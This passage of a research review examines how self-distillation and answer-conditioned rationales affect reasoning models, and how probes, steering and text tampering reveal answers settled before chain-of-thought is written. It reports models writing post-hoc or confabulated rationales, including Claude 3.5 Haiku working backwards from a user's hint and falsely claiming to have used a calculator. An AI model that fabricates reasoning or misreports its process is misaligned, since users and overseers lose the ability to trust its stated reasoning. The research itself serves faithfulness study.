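When the model could see the full solution, it expressed doubt less often, even relative to the length of its text. One problem asks for the number of ways to place eight rooks on same-colored squares of a 9 × 9 board so that none attacks another. Without the solution, the model considers several methods before it notices that the white squares split into two independent groups. With the solution, it states this early and goes straight to the calculation. Both responses reach 40,320, so a filter that checks only the final answer would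 treat them the same.

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses of each kind.

| Training responses | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.79% | 37.92% | 89.06% | 92.19% |
| Written without help | 51.04% | 40.00% | 87.66% | 90.93% |
| Written with the full solution | 20.21% | 12.71% | 57.03% | 65.52% |

Their explanation is that the second set teaches the student to write confidently even about steps that may be wrong. The hinted model did not need to express doubt about its steps because it had the solution, which the student will not have.

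SDPO had a similar effect, although the student wrote all the text. With full solutions, the same model's accuracy fell by about 40% of its original value on AIME 2024 and about 15% on AMC 2023, an easier contest. The decline on AIME was 45.9% for Qwen3-1.7B and 12.1% for Qwen3-8B, both in thinking mode. Letting the copy's weights follow the student's, even slowly, worsened the results. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which the student's growing confidence makes the copy more confident too.

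In one AIME problem, a solver must fill a 2 × 3 grid with digits so that the two numbers read across the rows add up to 999 and the three numbers read down the columns add up to 99. The SDPO-trained model correctly works out that the top row's digits must add up to 8 and each column's digits must add up to 9. It then drops the condition on the top row, counts ten choices for each column, and answers 1,000. It checks only that the example in the question fits, which could not reveal that it had counted too many grids. The GRPO-trained model keeps both conditions and gets the correct answer, 45.

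### Doubt, length or something else

The 800 hinted responses averaged about 2,000 tokens and the unhinted ones about 12,000. A model trained on the hinted responses may have learned to stop early because they were short, regardless of their wording. Lee and colleagues' length check doesn't rule this out, because their rationales were much longer. Kim and colleagues report no comparison at equal length, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of reasoning less.

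They tried to isolate the effect of the words in a further experiment with GRPO, in which no copy of the model sees the solution. Wherever the model wrote one of the ten words, they replaced its advantage A with min(A, −0.5), so that training discouraged the word even in correct responses. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. This shows that discouraging such words can lower accuracy. But "check" and "alternatively" often introduce actual checks and new approaches, so the penalty probably removed those along with the words. The experiment also doesn't settle whether accuracy fell because responses were shorter. A penalty on ten equally common words with no connection to doubt would have been a useful control.

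Other measurements suggest that more than style had changed. After SDPO, the average entropy of the DeepSeek model's next-token predictions fell from 0.378 to 0.248, so the model had become more certain as well as sounding it. The copy's predictions also differed unusually strongly from the student's on the ten words. For one form of "Hmm", the divergence was 6.8 times the average.

Kim and colleagues told the hinted model to solve the problem from scratch and include as much uncertainty as it could. This raised the number of uncertainty words per response from 8.8 to 31.4, far below the 182.5 it wrote without the hint, and training with this prompt still lowered accuracy substantially. RAVR's prompt relies on a similar instruction.

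These results may not apply to a bare-answer hint like STaR's. When Kim and colleagues removed the thinking part of the solution, leaving about 640 tokens, the length of the model's responses and its use of uncertainty words returned almost to normal. The model also missed the correct answer 22% of the time, so it was not simply copying what it saw. A bare answer contains even less than this shortened solution. Kim and colleagues rank the four kinds of help by how much information each gives about a correct response, but they prove only that the full solution gives at least as much as the others. On-policy training with the shortened solution was also less harmful than with the full one, although accuracy on AIME still ended below where it started.

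### Why the same method helps in chemistry

SDPO raised accuracy in chemistry while removing the same words. Kim and colleagues explain this by task coverage, meaning how varied the training problems are and how closely the test problems resemble them. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of six main types, and the test questions come from the same set. On LiveCodeBench, the model was trained and tested on the same 131 problems, with extra test cases held back for the final score. The mathematics model was trained on about 14,000 varied problems and tested on different ones. A model that has practiced a procedure many times can apply it directly, but on an unfamiliar problem it may need to detect that its first approach has failed.

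To test this, they trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training set, and its responses shrank to as little as an eighth of their former length. With 512 problems, it fell behind GRPO as its responses got shorter. On new problems, SDPO lowered accuracy most when the training set was smallest.

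This supports the view that SDPO suits narrow tasks better than broad ones. It doesn't show that coverage explains the difference between chemistry and mathematics, because the two also differ in subject, answer format and how much calculation they require. Testing on chemistry question types missing from the training set would measure the effect of coverage more directly.

### Removing the solution from the copy's prompt

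In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of showing the teacher the solution. They trained the thinking version of Qwen3-1.7B, which initially averaged 37.2% on three competitions, with the larger Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The student rose to 39.2% when the teacher saw only the question, but fell to 35.0% when the teacher also saw the solution. When the teacher was instead a copy of the student that saw the solution, the student fell to 30.8%. All three runs limited training responses to 4,096 tokens, so that limit can't explain the differences between them.

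Four other thinking models also lost accuracy, by 0.8 to 5.7 points. The losses appeared mainly when the token limit was high. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as before training or better, since their shorter responses were more likely to finish. With a limit of 32,000 or more, they matched or fell below their starting accuracy.

Kaur and colleagues also found that the teacher's grades favored words that begin a correction when it wasn't given the solution, but discouraged them when it was. Under Bayes' rule, the grade would turn negative only if the correction made success less likely. The simpler reading is that a model given a finished solution assigns a lower probability to corrections.

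Zhao and colleagues may have avoided this damage because they turned Qwen3's optional thinking mode off for the student and on for the copy. The student could then learn from the copy's thinking style as well as from the solution. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested these two influences separately in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*. With Zhao and colleagues' pairing, average accuracy across three model sizes rose from 53.5% to 56.2%. When they removed only the solution, it still reached 55.4%, so about 70% of the gain didn't require a solution. When both student and copy used thinking mode, accuracy fell to 50.7%.

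### Solutions to the wrong problem

In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) replaced the solution in the copy's prompt with one from a different problem. They stated in the prompt that this example was neither a solution nor a hint for the current question. If self-distillation works by passing on information from the solution, this change should remove most of the benefit.

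Training with solutions to other problems usually worked better than training with the right solutions. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on the three competitions was 20.4% before training, 31.1% after training with the right solutions and 41.4% after training with solutions to other problems. The table gives the same average for Qwen3-4B under more conditions. Both the student and the copy had thinking turned off.

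| What the copy saw besides the question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 18.7% |
| Nothing | 0.8% |
| The correct final answer | 15.3% |
| The solution to the same problem | 23.1% |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 26.1% |
| One algebra solution, used throughout | 28.5% |
| The same solution with an error that changes its answer | 29.6% |
| A solution to 1 + 1 | 4.3% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9% |

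Ichihara and colleagues conclude that a substantial worked example leads the copy to solve mathematics problems in a useful way, and that the student learns this behavior more than anything about the particular answer. If they are right, "rationalization" is a misleading name for the process, because a copy that has never seen the solution can't be explaining it.

The second row is a reason to be cautious about the others. If the copy had exactly the same prompt as the student, the two would make the same predictions for every token, and training would have nothing to change. But in this row, where the copy saw no solution, accuracy fell almost to zero. Something other than the missing solution must have caused the drop, perhaps the wording of the copy's prompt, and it could affect the other rows too. Each row also comes from a single training run, so small gaps, such as the one between the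 correct and faulty algebra solutions, may be due to chance.

Li and colleagues repeated part of the test with five models, always in matching modes, and found much smaller benefits. With training responses of up to 256 tokens, the right solution raised average accuracy by 0.9 points, an unrelated one lowered it by 0.7, and the final answer alone lowered it by 3.7. With responses of up to 1,024 tokens, all three lowered it. They also gave the copy wrong answers. Whether the answer was correct made little difference to Qwen3-1.7B or OLMo-3-7B-Think. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 34.0% to 39.9% with correct answers and to 42.2% with one set of wrong ones. OLMo-3-7B-Think's fell from 63.5% to 57.4% with correct answers and to 58.9% with the same kind of wrong ones.

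The studies disagree about how much damage bare answers do. Kaur and colleagues found that they did less damage than full solutions, which fits Kim and colleagues' account. In Li and colleagues' experiments, they did the most damage, even though the copy's most likely next token matched the student's 98.0% of the time, compared with 93.3% for full solutions. A weak signal can therefore still do damage. The studies used different loss functions and response lengths, and no experiment has yet shown which difference matters.

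Self-distillation does not always suppress doubt, either. Li and colleagues found that when the student and the copy both used thinking mode, responses became 17.9% longer as accuracy fell. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) reports that the ten uncertainty words became more common during self-distillation, and that wrong responses contained more of them than right ones. This does not show that doubt is harmful, because wrong responses may contain more doubt when the model is struggling. But these results do mean that suppressed uncertainty is at most one of the ways self-distillation can lower accuracy.

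### Changing the target or the copy's prompt

Several remedies from 2026 keep the solution and change how the student learns from it. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) limits the copy's influence at tokens where the student is uncertain, since reasoning could often take more than one path there. Purified OPSD uses a second copy that sees the solution but not the question to estimate which of the first copy's preferences come from the solution. It then suppresses those preferences, which serves much the same purpose as importance weights.

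*Steering the Teacher* (2026) uses two word lists, one of hesitations, such as "let me check" and "hold on", and one of references to the hint, such as "the provided solution" and "the user said". The second list shows that a copy that sees the solution can favor phrases the student has no reason to write, even when the student writes all the text. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) addresses overconfidence in a model's stated confidence in its answer. It trains the stated confidence towards an estimate based on the model's own attempts and leaves the targets for the reasoning unchanged.

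*Learning from Self-Generated Responses* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the solution with the student's own attempt. In this method, called Reliability-Uncertainty Self-Distillation, the copy sees one whole attempt by the student, with a warning that it may be misleading. The copy gets no information about the answer beyond what the student wrote, but it can see how the attempt ends while it grades the beginning.

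Since the attempt may be wrong, the model's original version rates it from 1 to 5. The training weight is

w = 0.5 × (rating − 1)/4 × confidence + 0.5 × uncertainty

where confidence is how strongly the judge favors one rating, and uncertainty is the student's average entropy divided by the highest value possible for its vocabulary. That maximum is very large. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and an average entropy of 0.4 nats, the uncertainty is only 0.03. An attempt rated 4 with a confidence of 0.8 would get 0.30 from the first term and less than 0.02 from the second. The judge's opinion therefore largely decides what the student learns from, unless its rating or its confidence is very low.

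Across eleven benchmarks, the method raised Qwen3-4B's average from 61.6% to 70.5% and Qwen3-8B's from 74.6% to 76.7%. Self-distillation with supplied solutions reached 65.0% and 74.6%, but those solutions were unverified responses from another language model, Llama 3.3, and may contain errors. More than a third of Qwen3-4B's gain came from one science benchmark, on which its score nearly doubled.

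Pan and colleagues want the student to become more confident in reasoning that the judge rates as reliable, whereas Kim and colleagues blame growing confidence for the loss of accuracy. The two positions are compatible if confidence does harm only when it comes from a solution the student can't see. Pan and colleagues did not test their models on AIME, where Kim and colleagues found the largest losses.

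## Tests for answers settled before the reasoning is written

A model trained on rationales whose writer already knew the answer might learn to choose an answer first and then argue for it. Researchers test for this by either altering the text to see whether the answer changes, or looking for the answer in the model's internal activity before it writes any reasoning.

### Tampering with the text

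Two studies from 2023 set the pattern for later tests. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Turpin and colleagues added superficial cues to prompts and found that models could take their answer from a cue and then write a rationale that justified it on other grounds. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut rationales short or inserted mistakes into them. On some tasks models still reached the same answer, so the written steps can't have produced it.

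Some newer models acknowledge cues more often. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added the kind of cue that Hase and Potts used, such as a professor's supposed opinion, to multiple-choice questions. When the cue changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. But a model trained on hinted rationales gets no hint when it is used, so it has no cue to acknowledge, and changing its rationale is the more relevant test.

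In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran that test on five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports is plausible. For each model and task, Cox and colleagues took 50 correct responses and either replaced the rationale with an ellipsis or had GPT-5 make small edits so that it implied the opposite answer. The table gives averages over the five models.

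| Task | Accuracy gained by writing a rationale | Answers changed by removing it | Answers changed by reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.2 points | 7% | 68% |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 points | 6% | 32% |
| Social judgments | −0.2 points | 1% | 18% |
| Sports | 9.4 points | 24% | 36% |

On anachronisms, the models hardly needed a rationale, yet they usually followed a misleading one. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models form an answer early but will give it up when the text argues against it. A test that only reverses the rationale would therefore miss the early answer.

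Removing the rationale shows only that a model can answer without one. The model may work out the answer at the moment it has to give it, and may rely on the rationale whenever there is one. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) similarly notes that when a method makes answers depend more on rationales, this doesn't show that the rationales reflect the model's internal reasoning.

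### Reading the answer from internal activity

To find out whether an answer exists before the rationale does, Cox and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long vector. They took the vector at the last token before the rationale, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". Over 500 training questions per task, they averaged the vectors for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

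w = μ_yes − μ_no

The score for a new question is the cosine of the angle between its vector and w. If the model is already likely to answer "yes", the score should be high. Cox and colleagues measured how well the score predicts the model's answer using AUC, the probability that a random question the model will answer "yes" scores higher than a random one it will answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

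At the best layer, the AUC averaged 0.996 for both anachronisms and social judgments, 0.91 for sports and 0.75 for logical deduction. The low AUC for logical deduction would fit with models working out much of the answer as they write, since rationales also helped most on that task. Sports fits this explanation less well, because rationales helped almost as much there even though the probe could usually predict the answer in advance.

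Results from the smallest Qwen model suggest that the probe detects the model's own answer rather than the correct one. The model got only 67% of the anachronism questions right, but the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988, so the probe must have predicted most of the mistakes too. Even so, an answer can be predictable before the model has settled on it. A question might contain something that reliably sends the later reasoning in one direction, and the probe might be detecting that.

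The logic results also support the concern about removing rationales. The same Qwen model never changed its answer to a logic question when the rationale was removed, yet the probe's AUC on these questions was only 0.71. It seems the model could reach an answer without a rationale but had not clearly settled on one before it began to write, at least not in a form that such a simple probe can detect.

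### Pushing the model towards the other answer

If w represents the answer, changing the activity along w should change the model's conclusion. Cox and colleagues tested this with a technique called steering. They added a multiple of w to the activity at every token after the prompt, pushing models away from answers they had got right. For comparison, they steered equally strongly in random directions at right angles to w.

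Steering along w always flipped more answers than the random pushes did, and the gap was widest in the two largest models. This comparison is necessary because strong random pushes flipped about half the answers, as one would expect from a model reduced to guessing between yes and no.

The rationales changed along with the answers. In one sports question, a model pushed towards "yes" wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made the sentence in the question plausible. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. In other cases, which they call non-entailment, the premises were still true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. One model correctly restated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then judged it implausible that limes were the cheapest.

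Hinted models make similar mistakes, as when GPT-J gave a rationale for an airport and then chose the train station. Steering, however, most often produced incoherent rationales, in which a premise was false and the conclusion didn't follow. GPT-5-mini classified 108 of a random sample of 200 steered rationales as incoherent, 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and five as sound. Incoherent rationales became more common as the steering got stronger.

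There are two other ways to explain the flipped answers. Steering continued through the final answer, so it could have acted directly on the word "yes" or "no", which would produce non-entailment. Or it could have given the model a false belief about Messi, and the model's written reasoning from that belief could then have determined its wrong answer. Cox and colleagues point out that the first explanation can't account for invented premises and the second can't account for non-entailment. But the first could explain some cases and the second the rest, and neither requires the model to have settled on an answer before reasoning.

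Stopping the steering just before the final answer would help separate these possibilities. Cox and colleagues leave that to future work and take no position on whether steering actually edits a pre-commitment. Their experiment does show that a direction estimated before the rationale is written can influence both the rationale and the answer.

### Models trained to reason at length

The effect was much weaker in GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested. The probe did well only on anachronisms, and steering flipped hardly any more answers than random steering did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes reasoning models rely more on what they write.

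In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) got a different result for another kind of decision, whether to call an external tool. They tested the reasoning models Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks. Before the first token of reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark. Its accuracy dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and then recovered. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

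At its strongest, steering changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the push. Steering along an unrelated direction changed none. In one example, a user asks the model to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool available sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replies that it can't play music. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered it towards calling a tool, it wrote that the request was about music but that the user might need the volume tool, and it set the volume to 100.

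Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with its thinking mode on than off. On one benchmark, the strongest steering towards tool use succeeded 62% of the time with thinking on and 29% with it off. If the reasoning had no influence on the decision, turning it on should have made no difference. The model may reason its way to the new decision, but the steering also acts on every token, so a longer response gets more of it.

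How early a model settles on an answer also depends on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on two multiple-choice tests: MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, and the graduate-level GPQA-Diamond. At each point in the reasoning, a probe predicted the final answer from the model's internal activity, and another language model, the monitor, identified which answer, if any, the text had reached so far. On MMLU-Redux, the probe was accurate almost from the start, and the monitor caught up much later. On GPQA-Diamond, both started near chance and improved together.

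Boppana and colleagues summarize this as the difference between the rates at which the probe and the monitor improve. The difference for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning may have come after the answer was settled even on hard questions. Changes of mind in the text appeared mostly in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot. Words like "wait" are therefore more than a habit of style, which fits Kim and colleagues' view that training them away can do harm.

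In multi-step arithmetic, there is little sign that models settle on an answer before writing the rationale. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?" Before the rationale began, probes could identify the value of A at most 26% of the time. Once the models were writing, the figure rose above 90% for every model. Kudo and colleagues then copied internal activity from one problem into another. Replacing activity within the rationale changed the final answer, but replacing activity within the question after the rationale was complete did not.

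CommonsenseQA, the test on which STaR's rationalization helped, seems closer to recall than to arithmetic. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) estimated Mistral-7B's initial preference on each question from the probabilities it assigned to the options without a rationale. When the model strongly favored one option, its rationales were shorter, gave fewer reasons against the alternatives and more often supported that option. This is a correlation, and easy questions may call for short rationales. But writing a rationale lowered the model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 71.1% to 69.0%.

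These results may help explain why, in Lee and colleagues' distillation study, training on hinted rationales lowered accuracy on hard mathematics problems but not on multiple-choice tests of knowledge. When a model can recall the answer, it depends less on its rationale, so learning to write worse rationales should reduce its accuracy less.

### An answer, or just the next word?

A probe that predicts the answer during the reasoning can be misleading, because a model must represent a word to write it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles that have several candidate answers. At the token just before a rationale first mentioned a wrong candidate, they trained one probe to predict that candidate and another to predict the final answer.

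For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, against 18.6% for guessing. The final answer became easy to read only just before the model wrote it, with accuracy rising from chance 16 tokens before to 85.7% one token before. Someone who saw only the 85.7% could easily conclude that the model had already settled on its answer.

However, when Han, Kim and Jeon tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with thinking turned on, the final answer was easier to read with a probe than the next candidate. The two experiments used different models, tasks and types of probe, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result. Cox and colleagues' probe is less exposed to the problem because it reads a point that is normally some way before the answer.

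### Following a hint through the model

These experiments all concern models that had no answer in the prompt, or at most a cue. The closest look at a model producing a hinted rationale comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers gave it a problem that required multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and wrote in the prompt that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate this cosine directly, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied by 5 to get 4. The true value is about 0.76, or 0.92 if the angle is in degrees.

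To see where the 0.8 came from, the researchers built an attribution graph, which maps how the model's internal features influenced one another and the next word. A feature here is a pattern of activity with a recognizable meaning. In the graph, the "4" from the user's hint and the "5" from the coming multiplication both feed a feature for 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, which made the model more likely to write an 8. The model divided the suggested answer by 5 to find the step that would lead to it.

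Two further tests support this reading. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" and division by 5 moved the model away from writing 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its working to reach the new one. The model calculated 8 whatever the user suggested on a problem it could solve, which required the square root of 64. The model claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, when it was given the cosine problem without a suggested answer, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

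The evidence comes from only one model and a handful of prompts, which the researchers chose with a good idea of what they would find. The method also misses some of the model's computation and doesn't explain why the model used the hint. But it does show a hinted model reasoning backwards, something Phan and colleagues' guide had failed to learn to do.

Backward reasoning is harmless for a problem like x³ + x = 222, where a model can check every step. The model can't check a value for the cosine of 23423, so when it works backwards, it invents a number that looks calculated. If the official answer to the problem were 4, an outcome filter would keep this rationale. A model trained on it without the hint would then learn to state a cosine it cannot compute.

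### What flawed steps teach a model

None of these experiments changes how a model is trained. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, did so with very small models, which they trained from scratch on two million examples of arithmetic modulo 97. Each example has a question, one step of reasoning and a solution:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

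A model might be trained on examples that solve 2 × 9 − 19 modulo 97 by writing the intermediate result, 18, and then the answer, 96 (18 − 19 is −1, which equals 96 modulo 97). It can learn to produce the answer in two ways. It can calculate 18 − 19 from the step it has just written, or it can ignore that step and calculate 2 × 9 − 19 from the question. On correct examples, both methods give the same text and the same training loss, so perfectly consistent reasoning doesn't show which one the model learned.

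Wang, Alazali and Zhong tested whether models use their written reasoning by changing a step and checking whether the answer changed. If the value in the step is changed from 18 to 50, a model that uses the step should answer 31, and one that skips it should still answer 96. Models trained on clean data used the step. The researchers suggest that training favors the simpler rule, since getting the answer from the step takes one operation and getting it from the question takes two. When they made the questions harder to solve without intermediate steps, models kept using the step under conditions where they had previously skipped it.

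They then damaged some of the training examples by replacing the 18 with a random number and leaving the correct solution in place. Models tolerated a small amount of damage, but beyond a threshold they began to ignore the step. With 10% of the steps and 1% of the questions damaged, a model first learned to use its reasoning. Its reasoning became less faithful with longer training, as the model grew uncertain whenever the question and the step disagreed and finally learned to skip the step.

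A damaged example is a simple version of a false positive. Zelikman and colleagues left open how to filter out false positives on tasks where guessing often succeeds. The toy experiment suggests that leaving them in may train a model to stop using the reasoning steps if those steps often fail to predict the answer.

Only some bad rationales should have this effect. When a hinted model pastes in an answer, as in the renovated house example, the answer doesn't follow from the steps, just as in the damaged arithmetic. But the invented cosine of 0.8 does lead to 4, so training on examples like that would reward a model for using its steps, even though they are false. If the toy result carries over, training on pasted answers should teach a model to ignore its reasoning, while training on reasoning worked backward from the answer should teach it to make things up. No one has tested this in a full-sized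 language model, and thresholds from a three-layer network are weak evidence of how much noise one could tolerate.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) compared released versions of the same models at different stages of training. Their benchmark has 7,186 problems in areas from mathematics to law. For each problem, they put a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. To count as faithful, the model must keep to one position or openly explain any change, both with and without the inserted argument. The inserted argument must also change either the position the model takes in its reasoning or its answer.

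Across twelve reasoning models, 49.7% of outputs failed. Most failures were inconsistencies after the insertion, such as when a model accepted the flawed argument and then gave a different answer without comment. The table shows the share of faithful outputs for two families of models. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate written rationales, and answer-conditioned rationales would normally enter training at this stage.

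| Training after the base model | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.33% | 65.87% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.05% | 61.38% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.74% | not tested |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.32% | 50.93% |

Adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. Han, Lee and Do attribute this to rewards that check the final answer and the format but not whether the two parts of the response agree. But reinforcement learning alone barely changed MiMo-7B's faithfulness, so the reward can't be the whole explanation.

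The definition of faithfulness also causes a problem when a model spots the inserted error, explains it and returns to its original answer. The model's position has not changed, so it counts as unfaithful under the printed formula, although many people would call this behavior ideal. Reinforcement learning could therefore lower models' scores by making them better at catching errors. This may be part of why *RFEval* seems to contradict Chua and Evans, who found that a model trained with reinforcement learning was much more open about cues.

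The table provides little evidence about answer-conditioned rationales. Fine-tuning barely changed MiMo-7B's score. Olmo-3-7B's score fell by 4.5 points, but its base version met the conditions for scoring on far fewer problems, so the two figures are hard to compare. The researchers also did not vary whether the writer of either model's training rationales had seen the answers.

### The comparison that is missing

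Pre-committed answers, or something very like them, occur in models that weren't trained mainly on answer-conditioned rationales, so none of these experiments can show that such training causes them. No published study seems to have trained one model on rationales written with the answer in view and a matched model on rationales written without it, then measured how faithful the models' own rationales were.

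Several studies come close to comparing the faithfulness of students trained on answer-conditioned and answer-blind rationales. Lee and colleagues trained matched copies of Qwen3-8B, but measured only accuracy and how early the answer appeared in the text. Peng and colleagues measured how strongly a visible answer shaped the training rationales, but tested the students only for performance. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness in *SCOTT*, but their teacher always saw an answer, so they had no students trained on rationales it wrote without seeing one. Accuracy can't substitute for a measure of faithfulness, because Han, Lee and Do found in *RFEval* that the two were almost unrelated after allowing for differences between models and tasks.

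Researchers already have the tools for the experiment. They could take two copies like those in Lee and colleagues' study, probe each just before its rationale begins, and then remove or alter the rationales. They would also need to test the original model the same way, since it may already settle some answers before writing a rationale.

The main difficulty would be timing. Lee and colleagues' hinted copy tended to state its answer earlier than the unhinted one, so a probe near the start might read the answer more easily in the hinted copy only because that copy is about to write it. Comparing solutions in which both copies first state the answer at about the same point would reduce this problem.
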